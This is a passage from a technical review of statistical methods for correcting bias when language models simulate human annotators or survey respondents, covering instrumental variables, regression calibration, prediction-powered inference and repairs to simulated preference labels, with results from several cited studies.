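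Another result fits the paper's conclusion less well. The Claude instrument lowered the coefficient on the interaction between the score and a second variable from 0.048 to 0.041. This drop does not rule out classical error, which can bias a coefficient in either direction when it affects several related terms. But Espinal Maya gives an estimate from an outside instrument only for this coefficient. That estimate is 0.234, and the Claude instrument moved the coefficient further from it.

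Espinal Maya also compared the Claude scores with GPT-4o-mini's on 114 tasks. The two Claude models' scores had a correlation of 0.77. GPT-4o-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with Haiku's and 0.31 with Sonnet's. Espinal Maya recommends instruments from the same model family because their scores agree more closely. Close agreement makes an instrument strong, but it can come from shared errors, which make the instrument invalid.

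These three correlations provide a rough test of whether the models' errors are independent. If they were, Spearman's formula would make each correlation the product of the square roots of the two models' reliabilities. Haiku's reliability would then be 0.77 × 0.41 / 0.31, or 1.02. That would leave no error in Haiku's scores to correct, which contradicts the 25% correction. More likely, the two Claude models share errors that GPT-4o-mini does not make, though with only 114 tasks some of the discrepancy could be chance.

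### Instruments without a second model

In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) propose a way to create an instrument from one model and one dataset. The analyst randomly splits the texts into two halves and has the model score them all. For each text in one half, the analyst finds the most similar text in the other half and uses that text's score as the instrument. Similar texts should have similar true scores, but the random errors in scoring them are independent.

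Canen and Enamorado tested this on artificial data with a true slope of −2. With 20,000 texts and a medium amount of noise, the typical error in the estimated slope (the root mean squared error) fell from 0.68 with ordinary regression to 0.17 with the instrument. When the same disturbance affected every text's score, the instrument reduced the typical error only slightly, from 1.01 to 0.92.

They also reanalysed a study that had used a topic model to measure how typical of women the language was in each of 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments. In the original regression, speeches with more typically female language received less applause (coefficient −0.100). With the instrument, the coefficient was −0.138. The coefficient for receiving any reaction barely changed, from −0.066 to −0.067.

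The method assumes that a model's average score for a text is the true score, so it corrects only for random variation around that average. With simulated annotators, the analyst would pair similar personas, such as two retired teachers from the same country. Any stereotype the model has of retired teachers will affect both ratings.

*Measurement Error-Robust Causal Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables* (Miles, Valeri and Coull, 2024) presents a method that needs no second measurement. It applies when an analyst wants the effect of an exactly measured variable but must control for a badly measured one. In the chatbot example, noise in the ratings created a false effect of age on use. If average ratings curve with age while the effect of age on use is linear, age squared can serve as the instrument for the rating. The method fails if average ratings also rise linearly with age,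 because age squared then adds no information about them. It also fails if the average error in the ratings depends on age, as it would if the ratings reflected a stereotype about age.

### Instruments from ensembles

Many prediction programs are *ensembles*, which combine the outputs of several smaller models. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. Yang and colleagues, whose comparison with SIMEX appeared earlier, developed ForestIV, which uses individual trees as instruments for one another.

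ForestIV uses labelled cases, whose true values are known, to choose trees. It discards trees whose predictions are related to another tree's errors, keeps those that predict the other tree's output well, and calculates the slope. It then rejects any result that differs significantly from the estimate given by a regression on the labelled cases alone.

For yes-or-no predictions, shared errors can partly offset the bias that arises because errors are correlated with the truth. Yang and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether a bank's customers would open a deposit account. Two trees' errors had an average correlation of 0.465, which would normally make one tree's predictions an invalid instrument for the other's. But errors in yes-or-no predictions are also correlated with the truth, in this case at −0.601. As a result, one tree's predictions had a correlation of only −0.061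 with another tree's errors, so the trees were nearly valid instruments. This offset depended on the particular forest and data, and there is no reason to expect it from a pair of language models.

Burtch, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *EnsembleIV*, remove the shared error instead of searching for trees without it. Using the labelled cases, they calculate

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_2, \varepsilon_1)}{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_1, \varepsilon_1)}$$

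and replace the instrument $\hat{Y}_2$ with $\hat{Y}_2 - \kappa\hat{Y}_1$, which is unrelated to the predictor's error.

In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.6, $\kappa$ is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The new instrument recovers the full slope instead of 0.77 of it, but its covariance with the predictor falls from 1.3 to 0.4, which makes the estimate less precise. If the two models made identical errors, $\kappa$ would be 1 and the instrument would vanish.

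Burtch and colleagues tested EnsembleIV on the same bank data, with 4,500 labelled records and about 40,700 unlabelled ones. They used the predictions to explain an artificial outcome with a true slope of 0.5. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.280, and three versions of EnsembleIV averaged between 0.353 and 0.442. Using the labelled records alone gave an average estimate of 0.503, but the standard error was 0.096, about twice EnsembleIV's.

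The same calculation could use two language models instead of two trees. It would need human judgements for some cases, since $\kappa$ depends on the first model's errors.

### When the judgement is the outcome

All these instruments correct error in a predictor, but in an attribute link the predictor is the attribute, which has no error to correct. A variable without error is its own best instrument, and using it as one reproduces the ordinary regression slope, including any bias from differential error. In case C, the stereotyped gap stays at 14 points. If a second model gives a gap of 12, the analyst learns that at least one of the models is wrong, but cannot tell from the two figures that the human gap is 8.

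An analyst could reverse the regression and use simulated ratings to predict the attribute, in which case a second model's ratings would be a valid instrument. Multiplying the slope from this instrumented regression by the slope from the original regression and taking the square root gives a corrected correlation. If the two models' ratings have equal spreads and equal links to the attribute, this is the same as Spearman's correction with the correlation between the models as the reliability. Like Spearman's correction, it makes the result worse when the models share a stereotype that exaggerates the link.

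Egami and Shin's method can be used when the outcome is a choice. It takes three or more imperfect labels for each case, such as choices by different language models, and infers each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement. The method allows these rates to vary with recorded features, so a model could make more mistakes for older annotators. The main assumption is that the models' mistakes are independent among cases with the same true label and the same features.

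Using repeated model judgements as instruments suits labelling texts better than simulating people. A text usually contains the information needed to label it, but a persona prompt does not determine what a person prefers. Among people with identical personas, a model's choices contain no information about who prefers which answer. If the analyst groups people only by age, the rest of the persona provides some information about preferences within each group, but every model receives the same persona and may misinterpret it in the same way.

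Using several models can still help show which attribute links need checking. Zerhoudi tested whether disagreement among the six models predicted when their average was wrong by more than 10 percentage points. An incorrect estimate had more disagreement than a correct one 87% of the time for differences between two countries, and 71% of the time for a single country's percentages. Disagreement cannot reveal constant errors that the models share, but these errors cancel out in the difference between countries.

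Low disagreement did not guarantee accuracy. Of the country differences for which the data could show whether the error exceeded 10 points, 64% were wrong by more than that. After Zerhoudi excluded the 20% with the most disagreement, 55% of the rest were still wrong by more than 10 points.

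## Correcting with a subsample of human judgements

Comparing models with people can reveal errors that all the models share, which comparing the models with one another cannot do. Suppose an analyst has simulated judgements for 10,000 annotators and human judgements from 400 of them. In this *human subsample*, the analyst can see how the simulation's errors vary with age, education or any other recorded attribute, and use this pattern to correct a slope calculated from all 10,000 annotators.

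One approach is to model how simulated judgements depend on human ones and then reverse the distortion. This works only if the model also holds for the 9,600 people without human judgements. The alternative is to subtract the simulated slope from the human slope in the subsample and add the difference to the overall simulated slope. This needs no model of the error, but the analyst must have chosen the 400 people in the subsample at random, with known probabilities.

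### When a simulation could replace people

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out the conditions under which an analyst could do without human judgements. The model's training data must not overlap with the cases used to test it, because a model may remember those cases and do worse on new ones. For example, a model trained on PRISM's ratings might simulate PRISM's participants better than it simulates other people. Replacing human judgements with simulated ones must also not change the averages that determine the estimate. For a link between an attribute and a preference, the simulation errors must therefore be unrelated to the attribute.

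High accuracy does not guarantee this. In the earlier example, labels that were 90% accurate still biased a regression by about 30%. Ludwig and colleagues prove more generally that a limit on the size of the errors also limits the bias, but that some pattern of errors within that limit will still bias the estimate. Only a simulation with no errors avoids bias in every possible analysis. For example, even if no simulated rating were more than 4 points off, an 8-point age gap could come out anywhere between 0 and 16.

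The choice of model and prompt can also change the result. Ludwig and colleagues had four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-mini, label the policy topics of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, using many versions of the prompt. They then regressed the topics on facts about each bill, such as its sponsor's party. The slopes varied widely between models and prompts. Without human labels, an analyst can't tell which slope to believe, and could keep changing the prompt until they got the result they wanted.

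### Modelling the error

*Regression calibration*, the standard correction in nutritional epidemiology, is designed for a badly measured predictor. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction*, describe two steps. The analyst first uses the subsample to regress the accurate measure on the inaccurate one, along with any other predictors. The analyst then divides the uncorrected slope by the slope from that regression:

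$$\beta_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{uncorrected}}}{\gamma}$$

In the earlier example of chatbot use, $\gamma$ is how many points the human rating rises for each extra point of the simulated rating. With the noisy ratings of case A, $\gamma$ is 0.735, and dividing the uncorrected slope of 0.0735 by it gives the true slope of 0.10. With the compressed ratings of case B, $\gamma$ is 1.04, and dividing the uncorrected slope of 0.104 by it also gives 0.10, whereas using a second model as an instrument gave 0.267. The method assumes that, among people with the same human rating, the simulation's errors are unrelated to chatbot use.

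When the judgement is the outcome, the analyst can use the formula from VanderWeele and Li, in which the simulated gap is $\gamma_2$ times the true gap plus a direct effect $\gamma_1$. Regressing the simulated ratings on the human ratings and age group in the subsample gives estimates of both. The corrected gap is then

$$\text{true gap} = \frac{\text{simulated gap} - \gamma_1}{\gamma_2}$$

In case B, the corrected gap is 3/0.375, or 8. In case C, where the model stereotypes by age, suppose $\gamma_2$ is 0.25 and $\gamma_1$ is 12. The corrected gap is (14 − 12)/0.25, which is also 8. But if the analyst estimated $\gamma_1$ as 11, the corrected gap would be 12, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies any error in the numerator by four.

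For choices between two answers, the analyst can use a *misclassification likelihood*. For a person with only a simulated choice, the probability that the choice is A is $p^* = a_0 + (1 - a_0 - a_1)\,p$, as before, where the preference share $p$ and the error rates $a_0$ and $a_1$ can differ by group. For a person in the subsample, the analyst uses the probability of the observed pair of human and simulated choices. The estimates are the preference shares and error rates that make all the data most probable.

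TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested their correction, maximum likelihood adjustment, on artificial datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 cases, of which 100 to 400 had human labels. The automatic labels were only about 72% accurate. When these labels were the outcome, maximum likelihood adjustment was the only one of three corrections whose estimates centred on the true slope, and it did so whether the mistakes were random or related to a predictor. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing human labels several times and combines the results, gave biased estimates, partly because it treats binary labels as normally distributed. A simpler likelihood method that used only the overall error rates came close when the mistakes were random, but it could not correct for errors that differed between groups.

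Maximum likelihood adjustment has weaknesses too. Its confidence intervals were inaccurate when there were few human labels. When the mistakes were related to a predictor, it needed a large dataset to be much more precise than the human labels alone. The error model also needs the right form. If a simulation does badly only for older women, a model with separate terms for age and sex but no interaction between them will miss this.

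### Adding the observed difference

The additive correction to a slope is

$$\beta_{\text{corrected}} = \beta_{\text{simulated, all}} + \left(\beta_{\text{human, subsample}} - \beta_{\text{simulated, subsample}}\right)$$

In case B, the simulated gap is 3 points and the human gap in a random subsample averages 8, so the average correction is +5 and the corrected gap averages 8. In case C, the simulated gap is 14, so the average correction is −6 and the corrected gap again averages 8. The analyst does not need to know whether the model compressed the scale or stereotyped people. Any one subsample will give a result somewhat above or below 8.

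*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, and *design-based supervised learning* (DSL) both use this idea. As Hullman and colleagues explain, PPI starts from the human estimate and uses the simulated judgements to make it more precise, while DSL starts from the simulated estimate and removes its error. For a simple average and a simple random subsample, DSL and the original form of PPI give the same answer.

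PPI assumes that the people in the subsample come from the same population as the simulated annotators, and that the model was not trained on their answers. DSL lets the analyst sample some people more often than others if each person's chance of selection is known. If the analyst samples 10% of younger annotators and 40% of older ones, each younger person's error counts 10 times and each older person's 2.5 times. Volunteers do not meet this requirement because their chances of taking part are unknown. If the older volunteers are unusually keen on chatbots, the subsample shows the simulation's error for enthusiasts rather than for older people in general.

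Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced DSL in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* and tested it on 18 text-labelling tasks. Its estimates had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. They designed it for researchers who have all their texts from the start, and they list a shift to a different population as a limitation.

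Ludwig and colleagues tested the additive correction on the bills from Congress. They drew 5,000 bills at random, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of model, prompt, topic and predictor. The uncorrected slopes were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were nearly unbiased. On average, the corrected slopes were closer to the truth than slopes from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels. The correction makes it harder to obtain a desired result by changing the prompt, because the corrected slope estimates the same quantity whichever prompt the analyst uses.

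As with instruments, these gains may not carry over from labelling texts to simulating people, because a persona leaves most of a person's tastes unknown. PPI and DSL also correct only a summary, such as a slope or an average, and leave the individual answers unchanged, as Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*.

### The price of a precise gap

An unbiased estimate can still be too imprecise to be useful. With 200 human judgements from each age group and a standard deviation of about 25 within each group, the standard error of the age gap is

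$$\sqrt{\frac{25^2}{200} + \frac{25^2}{200}} = 2.5$$

The 95% confidence interval for a gap of 8 then runs from 3.1 to 12.9. Simulated judgements can narrow it only to the extent that they predict how people within each age group differ. To use them efficiently, the analyst gives them a weight, $w$:

$$\beta_w = \beta_{\text{human, subsample}} + w\left(\beta_{\text{simulated, all}} - \beta_{\text{simulated, subsample}}\right)$$

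With $w = 1$, this is the additive correction above, and with $w = 0$ the simulation has no influence. The two simulated slopes are equal on average, so the estimate centres on the human slope at any weight, but the weight affects its precision. If the simulated slope is higher in the subsample than overall, the subsample probably contains older people with unusually high ratings or younger people with unusually low ones, so the formula lowers the human slope to compensate. If the simulation predicts individuals poorly, the full adjustment ($w = 1$) adds more noise than it removes.

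With unlimited simulated judgements, the best weight is the slope of the human ratings on the simulated ratings within age groups. It multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, where $\rho^2$ is the share of within-group human variance that the simulation explains. GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of the variance between people in the digital-twin megastudy described earlier, and its answers were 0.63 times as spread out as theirs. If both figures also held within age groups, the results would be:

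| Estimate of the age gap | Standard error | Equivalent number of human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human judgements alone | 2.50 | 400 |
| With unlimited simulation, weight 1 | 2.66 | 353 |
| With unlimited simulation, best weight (0.33) | 2.44 | 418 |

At the best weight, an unlimited supply of simulated judgements improves precision as much as 18 more human judgements would. Those 18 would cost about 12 dollars at the 67 cents per label estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. At full weight, the simulated judgements make the estimate less precise than it would be with the human judgements alone. In general, full weight helps only if the correlation between human and simulated ratings is more than half the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the human one. Here the correlation is 0.21, which is below the required 0.315.

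Ten simulated annotators for every human one lower the standard error from 2.5 to 2.45, and adding more would hardly help. To halve it from 2.5 to 1.25, the analyst would need 1,600 human judgements instead of 400, which would cost about 800 dollars more at 67 cents each.

A better model could help much more. If it explained 61% of the variance, the most possible in Twin-2K-500 given people's own inconsistency, 400 human judgements would give as precise an estimate as about 1,030 without the model. The gain can also be larger when annotators judge different chatbot answers, because some of the variation in their ratings then comes from the quality of the answers, which models predict better than personal taste.

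For a gap between two groups, regression calibration can give exactly the same result as weighted PPI. If the analyst predicts human ratings from simulated ratings and age group, then compares the average predictions for each age group, the result equals PPI with the within-group slope as its weight. This estimate is justified even if the prediction equation is wrong, provided the analyst chose the subsample at random. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume that the equation also holds outside the subsample.

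### What 100 human answers can do

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* tested these methods on three questions. One asked 8,500 Americans what they had eaten in the past day, and two came from Pew surveys about living standards and the Supreme Court. The researchers simulated the answers with four models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, and corrected the averages using 100 human answers.

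The simulated averages were off by 35% to 86% before correction, depending on how the researchers had prompted or trained the models, and by 3% to 5% after correction with the best weight. However, this improvement is weak evidence that simulation is useful, because the average of the 100 human answers is already unbiased. The simulation adds precision, equivalent on average to collecting between 1% and 7% more human answers. The best result was 14%, for personas based on people's earlier answers about food.

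At full weight, the correction reduced precision as much as discarding 32% to 43% of the human answers would. The best weights were only about 0.15 for food, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The analyst has to estimate the weight from the same small subsample, and the researchers cite work by Mani and colleagues showing that this can reduce precision when the simulation predicts people poorly. Even the recommended weighting is therefore not certain to improve precision.

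More capable models may increase the gain. With personas based on earlier answers, GPT-4o mini added the equivalent of 18%, 16% and 4% more human answers on the three questions, more than any of the smaller models. But on a fourth question, about how much money people would want to join a risky vaccine trial, no simulation method added more than 2%. Using participants' own earlier answers instead of simulated ones added 584%, so the limit was how little information the models had about each person.

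Broska and colleagues found a similarly modest gain in a much larger study, described by Hullman and colleagues, that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies that the simulation explained roughly 12% of the variance. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the errors reliably would be just as happy using the human data alone. For an age gap with the numbers above, they probably would be.

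Correcting the overall average of simulated answers does not correct the link between an attribute and those answers. In the food survey, the researchers added the same number of calories to every answer from a fine-tuned model to match the corrected overall average. The error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%, and the simulated difference between men and women did not change. Correcting that difference requires estimating the error separately for each sex, which takes more human answers.

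Human answers can also be used to fine-tune the model, but the same answers cannot then be used to correct it. A model fits its training examples better than new ones, so reusing them would underestimate its errors. With 1,000 human answers, the researchers found the lowest error when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction.

### Rare groups

The groups that are hardest to recruit need human judgements most. Suppose 5% of annotators belong to a minority group. A random sample of 400 would include about 20 of them, and the standard error of the gap between them and everyone else would be 5.7 points. Adding unlimited simulated judgements of the quality assumed above would lower it only to 5.6. Sampling 200 people from each group instead would lower it to 2.5, although recruiting from a small minority may cost far more per person.

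*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) proposes a way to decide which groups need extra human labels. Its method, *perspective-driven inference*, first collects some labels at random, then uses the annotators' attributes to predict where the model's squared error is largest and collects more labels there. As in DSL, the estimate gives less weight to each person in a heavily sampled group.

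They tested how well the method estimates each age group's average rating of the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. For each task, they took 1,000 human ratings and used 200 as the human subsample. The table compares GPT-5.2 with a persona prompt, PPI with a random subsample, and perspective-driven inference. Coverage is the share of 20 trials in which the 95% confidence interval contained the group's actual average, and the error is in percentage points.

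| Task and method | Coverage, ages 18–34 | Coverage, 35–49 | Coverage, 50+ | Error, ages 18–34 | Error, 35–49 | Error, 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness: persona prompt | 100% | 95% | 85% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| Politeness: PPI | 100% | 100% | 85% | 2.9 | 2.5 | 13.6 |
| Politeness: perspective-driven | 90% | 95% | 95% | 5.5 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| Offensiveness: persona prompt | 25% | 0% | 15% | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 |
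| Offensiveness: PPI | 100% | 95% | 90% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Offensiveness: perspective-driven | 95% | 95% | 95% | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

On offensiveness, the persona prompt was off by 28 points for people aged 50 and over, and either correction using human labels cut this to between 5 and 6. Models other than GPT-5.2 had the same problem. Mehrotra and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three kinds of prompt each, and no uncorrected combination reached 95% coverage on either task. Median coverage was 45% for politeness and 9% for offensiveness. Persona prompts were often worse than prompts with a few labelled examples. On offensiveness, Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 48 points with a persona and 5 points with examples.

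The benefit of choosing whom to ask is much less certain. For politeness, the method collected 33% more labels from the oldest group than random sampling did, which reduced the error for that group by 2.4 points. For offensiveness, it collected 19% more, which reduced the error by 0.4 points. The rise in coverage from 85% to 95% for politeness is a difference of only two trials out of 20. Even with the extra labels, the oldest group averaged only 12 labels in the politeness test.

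Estimates for the younger groups became worse, although these groups lost very few labels. Unequal weights are a likely reason, since a few heavily weighted people can add a lot of noise. Worse estimates for the younger groups matter because an attribute link depends on the estimates for both groups being compared. If the errors for the youngest and oldest groups are independent, perspective-driven inference lowers the error in the estimated gap between them from about 14 to 12.5 points for politeness, but raises it from about 6 to 9 points for offensiveness.

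The method also needs the model's errors to differ between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues tried gpt-oss-120b on three further datasets, covering irony, sarcasm and hate speech. They found no significant difference in error between groups in any of 21 tests, after correcting for the number of comparisons. On the sarcasm dataset, the model's error rate was highest for Black evaluators. The method raised their share of the human labels by 38%, but the error in their estimated average fell only from 8.7 to 8.2 points, and the average error across ethnic groups rose.

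Squared error is also an imperfect guide to where human judgements are needed. It is large both when the simulated average for a group is wrong and when the group's members disagree. An analyst who only wants to estimate the gap between two equally varied groups can do well by collecting the same number of human judgements from each.

### New populations and new tasks

An analyst may want to reuse a correction from an earlier study instead of collecting new human judgements. Li and colleagues derive when this works for a judgement used as a predictor. The calibration slope carries over if the simulation distorts ratings in the same way in the earlier and new populations, and if people's true ratings have the same variance in both after allowing for the other predictors. The true ratings can differ in their averages and the shape of their distribution.

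Suppose the analyst corrected the noisy ratings of case A with a calibration slope from a population whose human ratings had a variance of 900 instead of 625. With the same noise, the calibration slope would be 900/1,125, or 0.80, instead of 0.735. The corrected slope for chatbot use would then be 0.092, which is below 0.10 but closer to it than the uncorrected 0.074. Li and colleagues find that calibration usually reduces bias even when the variances differ somewhat, but it can increase bias if the populations differ greatly.

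Reusing an additive correction for an attribute link is riskier because it works only if the model's error in the difference between groups is the same everywhere. The error varied in the ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues compared, where the simulated gap between Black and White annotators needed a correction of −3.6 points for offensiveness but +7.7 for politeness. Applying the offensiveness correction to politeness would have moved the simulated gap from −4.8 to −8.4, further from the human gap of 2.9.

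A subsample from the right population may still not be random, since many researchers recruit students or online volunteers. For such cases, Hullman and colleagues point to a method by Guerdan and colleagues that combines a model of who takes part with a model of how people answer. The estimate is valid if either model is right, but both could be wrong if volunteers differ from other people in ways that the recorded attributes don't capture.

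### When people's own judgements are noisy

All these corrections treat the human judgement as the truth, although people do not always give the same answer twice. For ratings, this inconsistency does not bias the gap in points, as in case A, and the standard deviation of 25 already accounts for the resulting loss of precision.

Regression calibration also tolerates random error in the human ratings. Li and colleagues call such an imperfect reference an "alloyed gold standard" and assume that its errors are unrelated to those of the cheaper measure. This assumption would fail if annotators secretly consulted a chatbot, because their ratings would share the simulation's errors. The subsample would then make the simulation look more accurate than it is.

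Choices between two answers are harder to correct because random slips shrink the human gap as well. Suppose people who compare the same two answers twice make the same choice 80% of the time, and their slips are independent and equally likely in both directions. Each choice then has an 11% chance of being a slip, and a 10-point gap in stable preferences appears as 7.7 points in the human data. PPI and DSL would correct the simulated gap to 7.7 points, which correctly predicts the gap in a survey but underestimates the gap in stable preferences.

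Maximum likelihood adjustment has the same limitation, because it assumes that human labels contain no errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues say that the method could be extended to handle both human and automated errors, but that this would make it considerably more complex and require further assumptions. Asking some annotators the same question twice would let the analyst estimate how often people make mistakes and whether older and younger annotators make them equally often.

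## Repairing simulated labels before training on them

With enough human judgements, an analyst can correct the age gap in a set of simulated ratings. But a developer trains a reward model on the individual labels, and the corrections described so far don't change those.

Shifting or stretching the simulated ratings can fix the slope without changing any training pair. In case B, adding 2.5 points to every older annotator's ratings and subtracting 2.5 from every younger annotator's restores the 8-point gap. But suppose one older annotator would have given answer A 40 points and answer B 80, and her simulated ratings are 66 and 60. The correction raises them to 68.5 and 62.5, so she still appears to prefer A and the reward model still trains on the wrong choice. Stretching the scale would not help either, because it keeps her two ratings in the same order.

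If the labels are choices, the analyst has to switch some of them, but can't tell which ones from the share of the group that prefers A. If 60% of older annotators prefer A and the simulation assigns A to a random 53%, switching a random 7% of the group from B to A brings the share back to 60%, but raises the proportion of correct labels only from 50.6% to 52%.

Wrong individual labels do no harm to an ordinary reward model if the share of people preferring each answer is right for every pair, because the model learns only that share. But a corrected slope is an average over many pairs, so the share can still be wrong for individual pairs. Suppose 80% of older annotators prefer A in one pair and 40% in another, and the simulation gives 53% in both. Raising both to 60% corrects the average, but the labels for the second pair still favour A, the less popular answer. A personalised reward model,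 which scores answers for a particular person, also needs the individual labels to be right.

### Matching each question's answers

One way to repair the labels is to change simulated answers until the distribution for each question matches the human one. For ordered answers, this means replacing the highest simulated answers with the highest human answers, and so on down the scale.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested this on six models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Llama-3.3-70B. They used 100 questions from each of two US surveys, the World Values Survey and ANES. They matched the distribution of simulated answers to that of real answers separately within each demographic group, such as women in their thirties. This essentially corrects the group averages, and therefore the links between the answers and the attributes that define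 the groups.

They then checked whether the simulated people resembled real ones across all 100 answers. For each real person, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated person and to the most similar other real person. The score is the 95th percentile of the first distance divided by the 95th percentile of the second. A score of 1 means the simulated people cover the population as well as a second human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

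| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models, unadjusted | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, distributions matched | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the human distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| A second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A *Gaussian copula* is a statistical model that reproduces the human distribution of answers to each question and approximately reproduces the correlation between each pair of questions. It doesn't use a language model. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to data from the same people they used for the evaluation, so it serves as a benchmark for what human data can provide.

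Matching helped every model. The matched answers also did slightly better than independent draws from the same distributions, so the models' answers contained some information about which answers go together. They contained much less than the human correlations do. On the World Values Survey, the copula improved on independent draws by 0.117, while the matched models improved on them by only 0.008 to 0.032. Simulating more people did not close the gap. With 10,000 unadjusted simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that scale still scored above 1.

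Kumagae and Kaneko also prove that one published test of correlation structure cannot detect this failure. The test compares group averages, so shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group doesn't change its result. On the World Values Survey, independent draws scored 0.994 on this test, while two halves of the human data scored 0.995 against each other. A developer who checked simulated preference labels this way could accept a dataset that assigned labels to the wrong people.

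### Adjusting the correlations

If the combinations of answers are wrong, an analyst could try to correct the correlations directly. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, did this for correlations distorted when a model answers for ten people in one request, so that each simulated person's answers can influence the next person's. In data from the European Social Survey, the average strength of a correlation was 0.19 among real people, compared with 0.36 when Qwen3.8-27B simulated one person per request and 0.46 when it simulated ten. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average rose from 0.36 with one person per request to 0.60 with ten.

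Robinson adjusted the answers from the ten-person requests so that their correlations moved towards those from the one-person requests. The adjustment used no human answers. In all six combinations of dataset and model, it reduced the average error in the correlations but made the distributions of the individual variables less accurate.

Most of the improvement came from weakening every correlation. Multiplying them all by the same number achieved between 93% and 101% of the gain. In a US health survey, the adjusted correlations were still less accurate than guessing zero for every pair of variables.

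Reducing the correlation error did not always improve the regressions. In census data on workers in Massachusetts, the adjustment raised the average error in Qwen's regression coefficients from 0.032 to 0.124, although it lowered the error in some other datasets. The census result deserves some caution because too many of the ten-person requests for that dataset returned invalid answers.

Another version kept every answer but reassigned the answers among people in the same group. This preserves the distributions exactly, and it reduced the correlation error in 17 of 18 runs. But it risks weakening the links between answers and attributes that weren't used to form the groups. If the groups combine age and sex, reassignment preserves the age gap but may not preserve an education gap, because answers can move from a graduate to someone who left school at 16.

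Simulating one person per request avoids the extra distortion. It takes more requests, and Robinson found that it made the individual distributions slightly less accurate.

### Giving personas stable differences

Correlations can also be too strong because the persona contains little besides a party affiliation, from which the model derives most opinions. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured this in three US surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance in simulated answers as in human ones. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of their three models, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other two answered them separately.

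Asking for more diverse answers or raising the temperature weakened the correlations, but mainly by making answers more random. With these changes, people simulated by Qwen3.8-27B switched sides on an issue in 15% to 18% of repeated questions. Real people did so in 8% of cases when researchers asked them again ten days later.

Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona additional fixed traits, including a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and departures from the party line on particular issues, such as being "somewhat more conservative" on climate than others with similar politics. Personas with little interest in politics depart from the party line more often. The researchers then made each persona's answers more consistent and matched the distribution of answers within each party to human survey totals.

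This worked better than adding randomness. They compared methods at 90% of human reliability, so that none could improve its correlations just by answering at random. The new personas had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of survey and open model. In one survey of 14 questions, correlations simulated with the new personas typically differed from the human ones by about 0.17, compared with 0.23 for the best alternative and 0.12 between two human samples. Adding irrelevant hobbies and routines to the persona didn't help in the same way, so the improvement didn't come from the longer prompt. But with GPT-6.1-Sol, the new personas did worse than a simple instruction to be diverse when both used the party totals.

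The correct gap between parties came from the human totals, while the traits added variety within each party. The researchers drew those traits at random, without looking at any real person's answers, so a simulated Democrat who is conservative on climate does not correspond to any particular Democrat in the survey. The method could make a pooled dataset more realistic, but it cannot repair the labels of a known annotator. It has also been tried only on American political questions, and political parties do not have positions on preferences such as how long a chatbot's answer should be.

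### Mixing simulated and human annotations

A developer with some human labels can add simulated ones for groups that have too few. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* with DEM-MoE, a model that predicts how a given person will rate a text. It contains several small networks, called experts, and uses two or three of them for each prediction, depending on the text and the annotator's identity and demographic attributes. Annotators from similar groups can therefore share an expert.

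The simulated labels came from persona prompts. Across five datasets, the best of four models, Llama-3.3-70B, predicted individual ratings better than the dataset's average rating did for offensiveness, toxicity and the safety of chatbot conversations, but worse for politeness and how well doctors communicate. On politeness, its typical error was 0.93 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.85 for the average.

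Xu and colleagues tested different amounts of simulated data and three ways of using it. They trained on it first and then on human labels, mixed the two equally, or gave each simulated label a weight:

$$w = \frac{A}{T \times P}$$

Here $A$ is higher when simulated ratings for the persona's demographic groups are closer to human ratings, $T$ is the error for a cluster of similar annotators, and $P$ is that cluster's share of the data. Labels for rare groups therefore get more weight.

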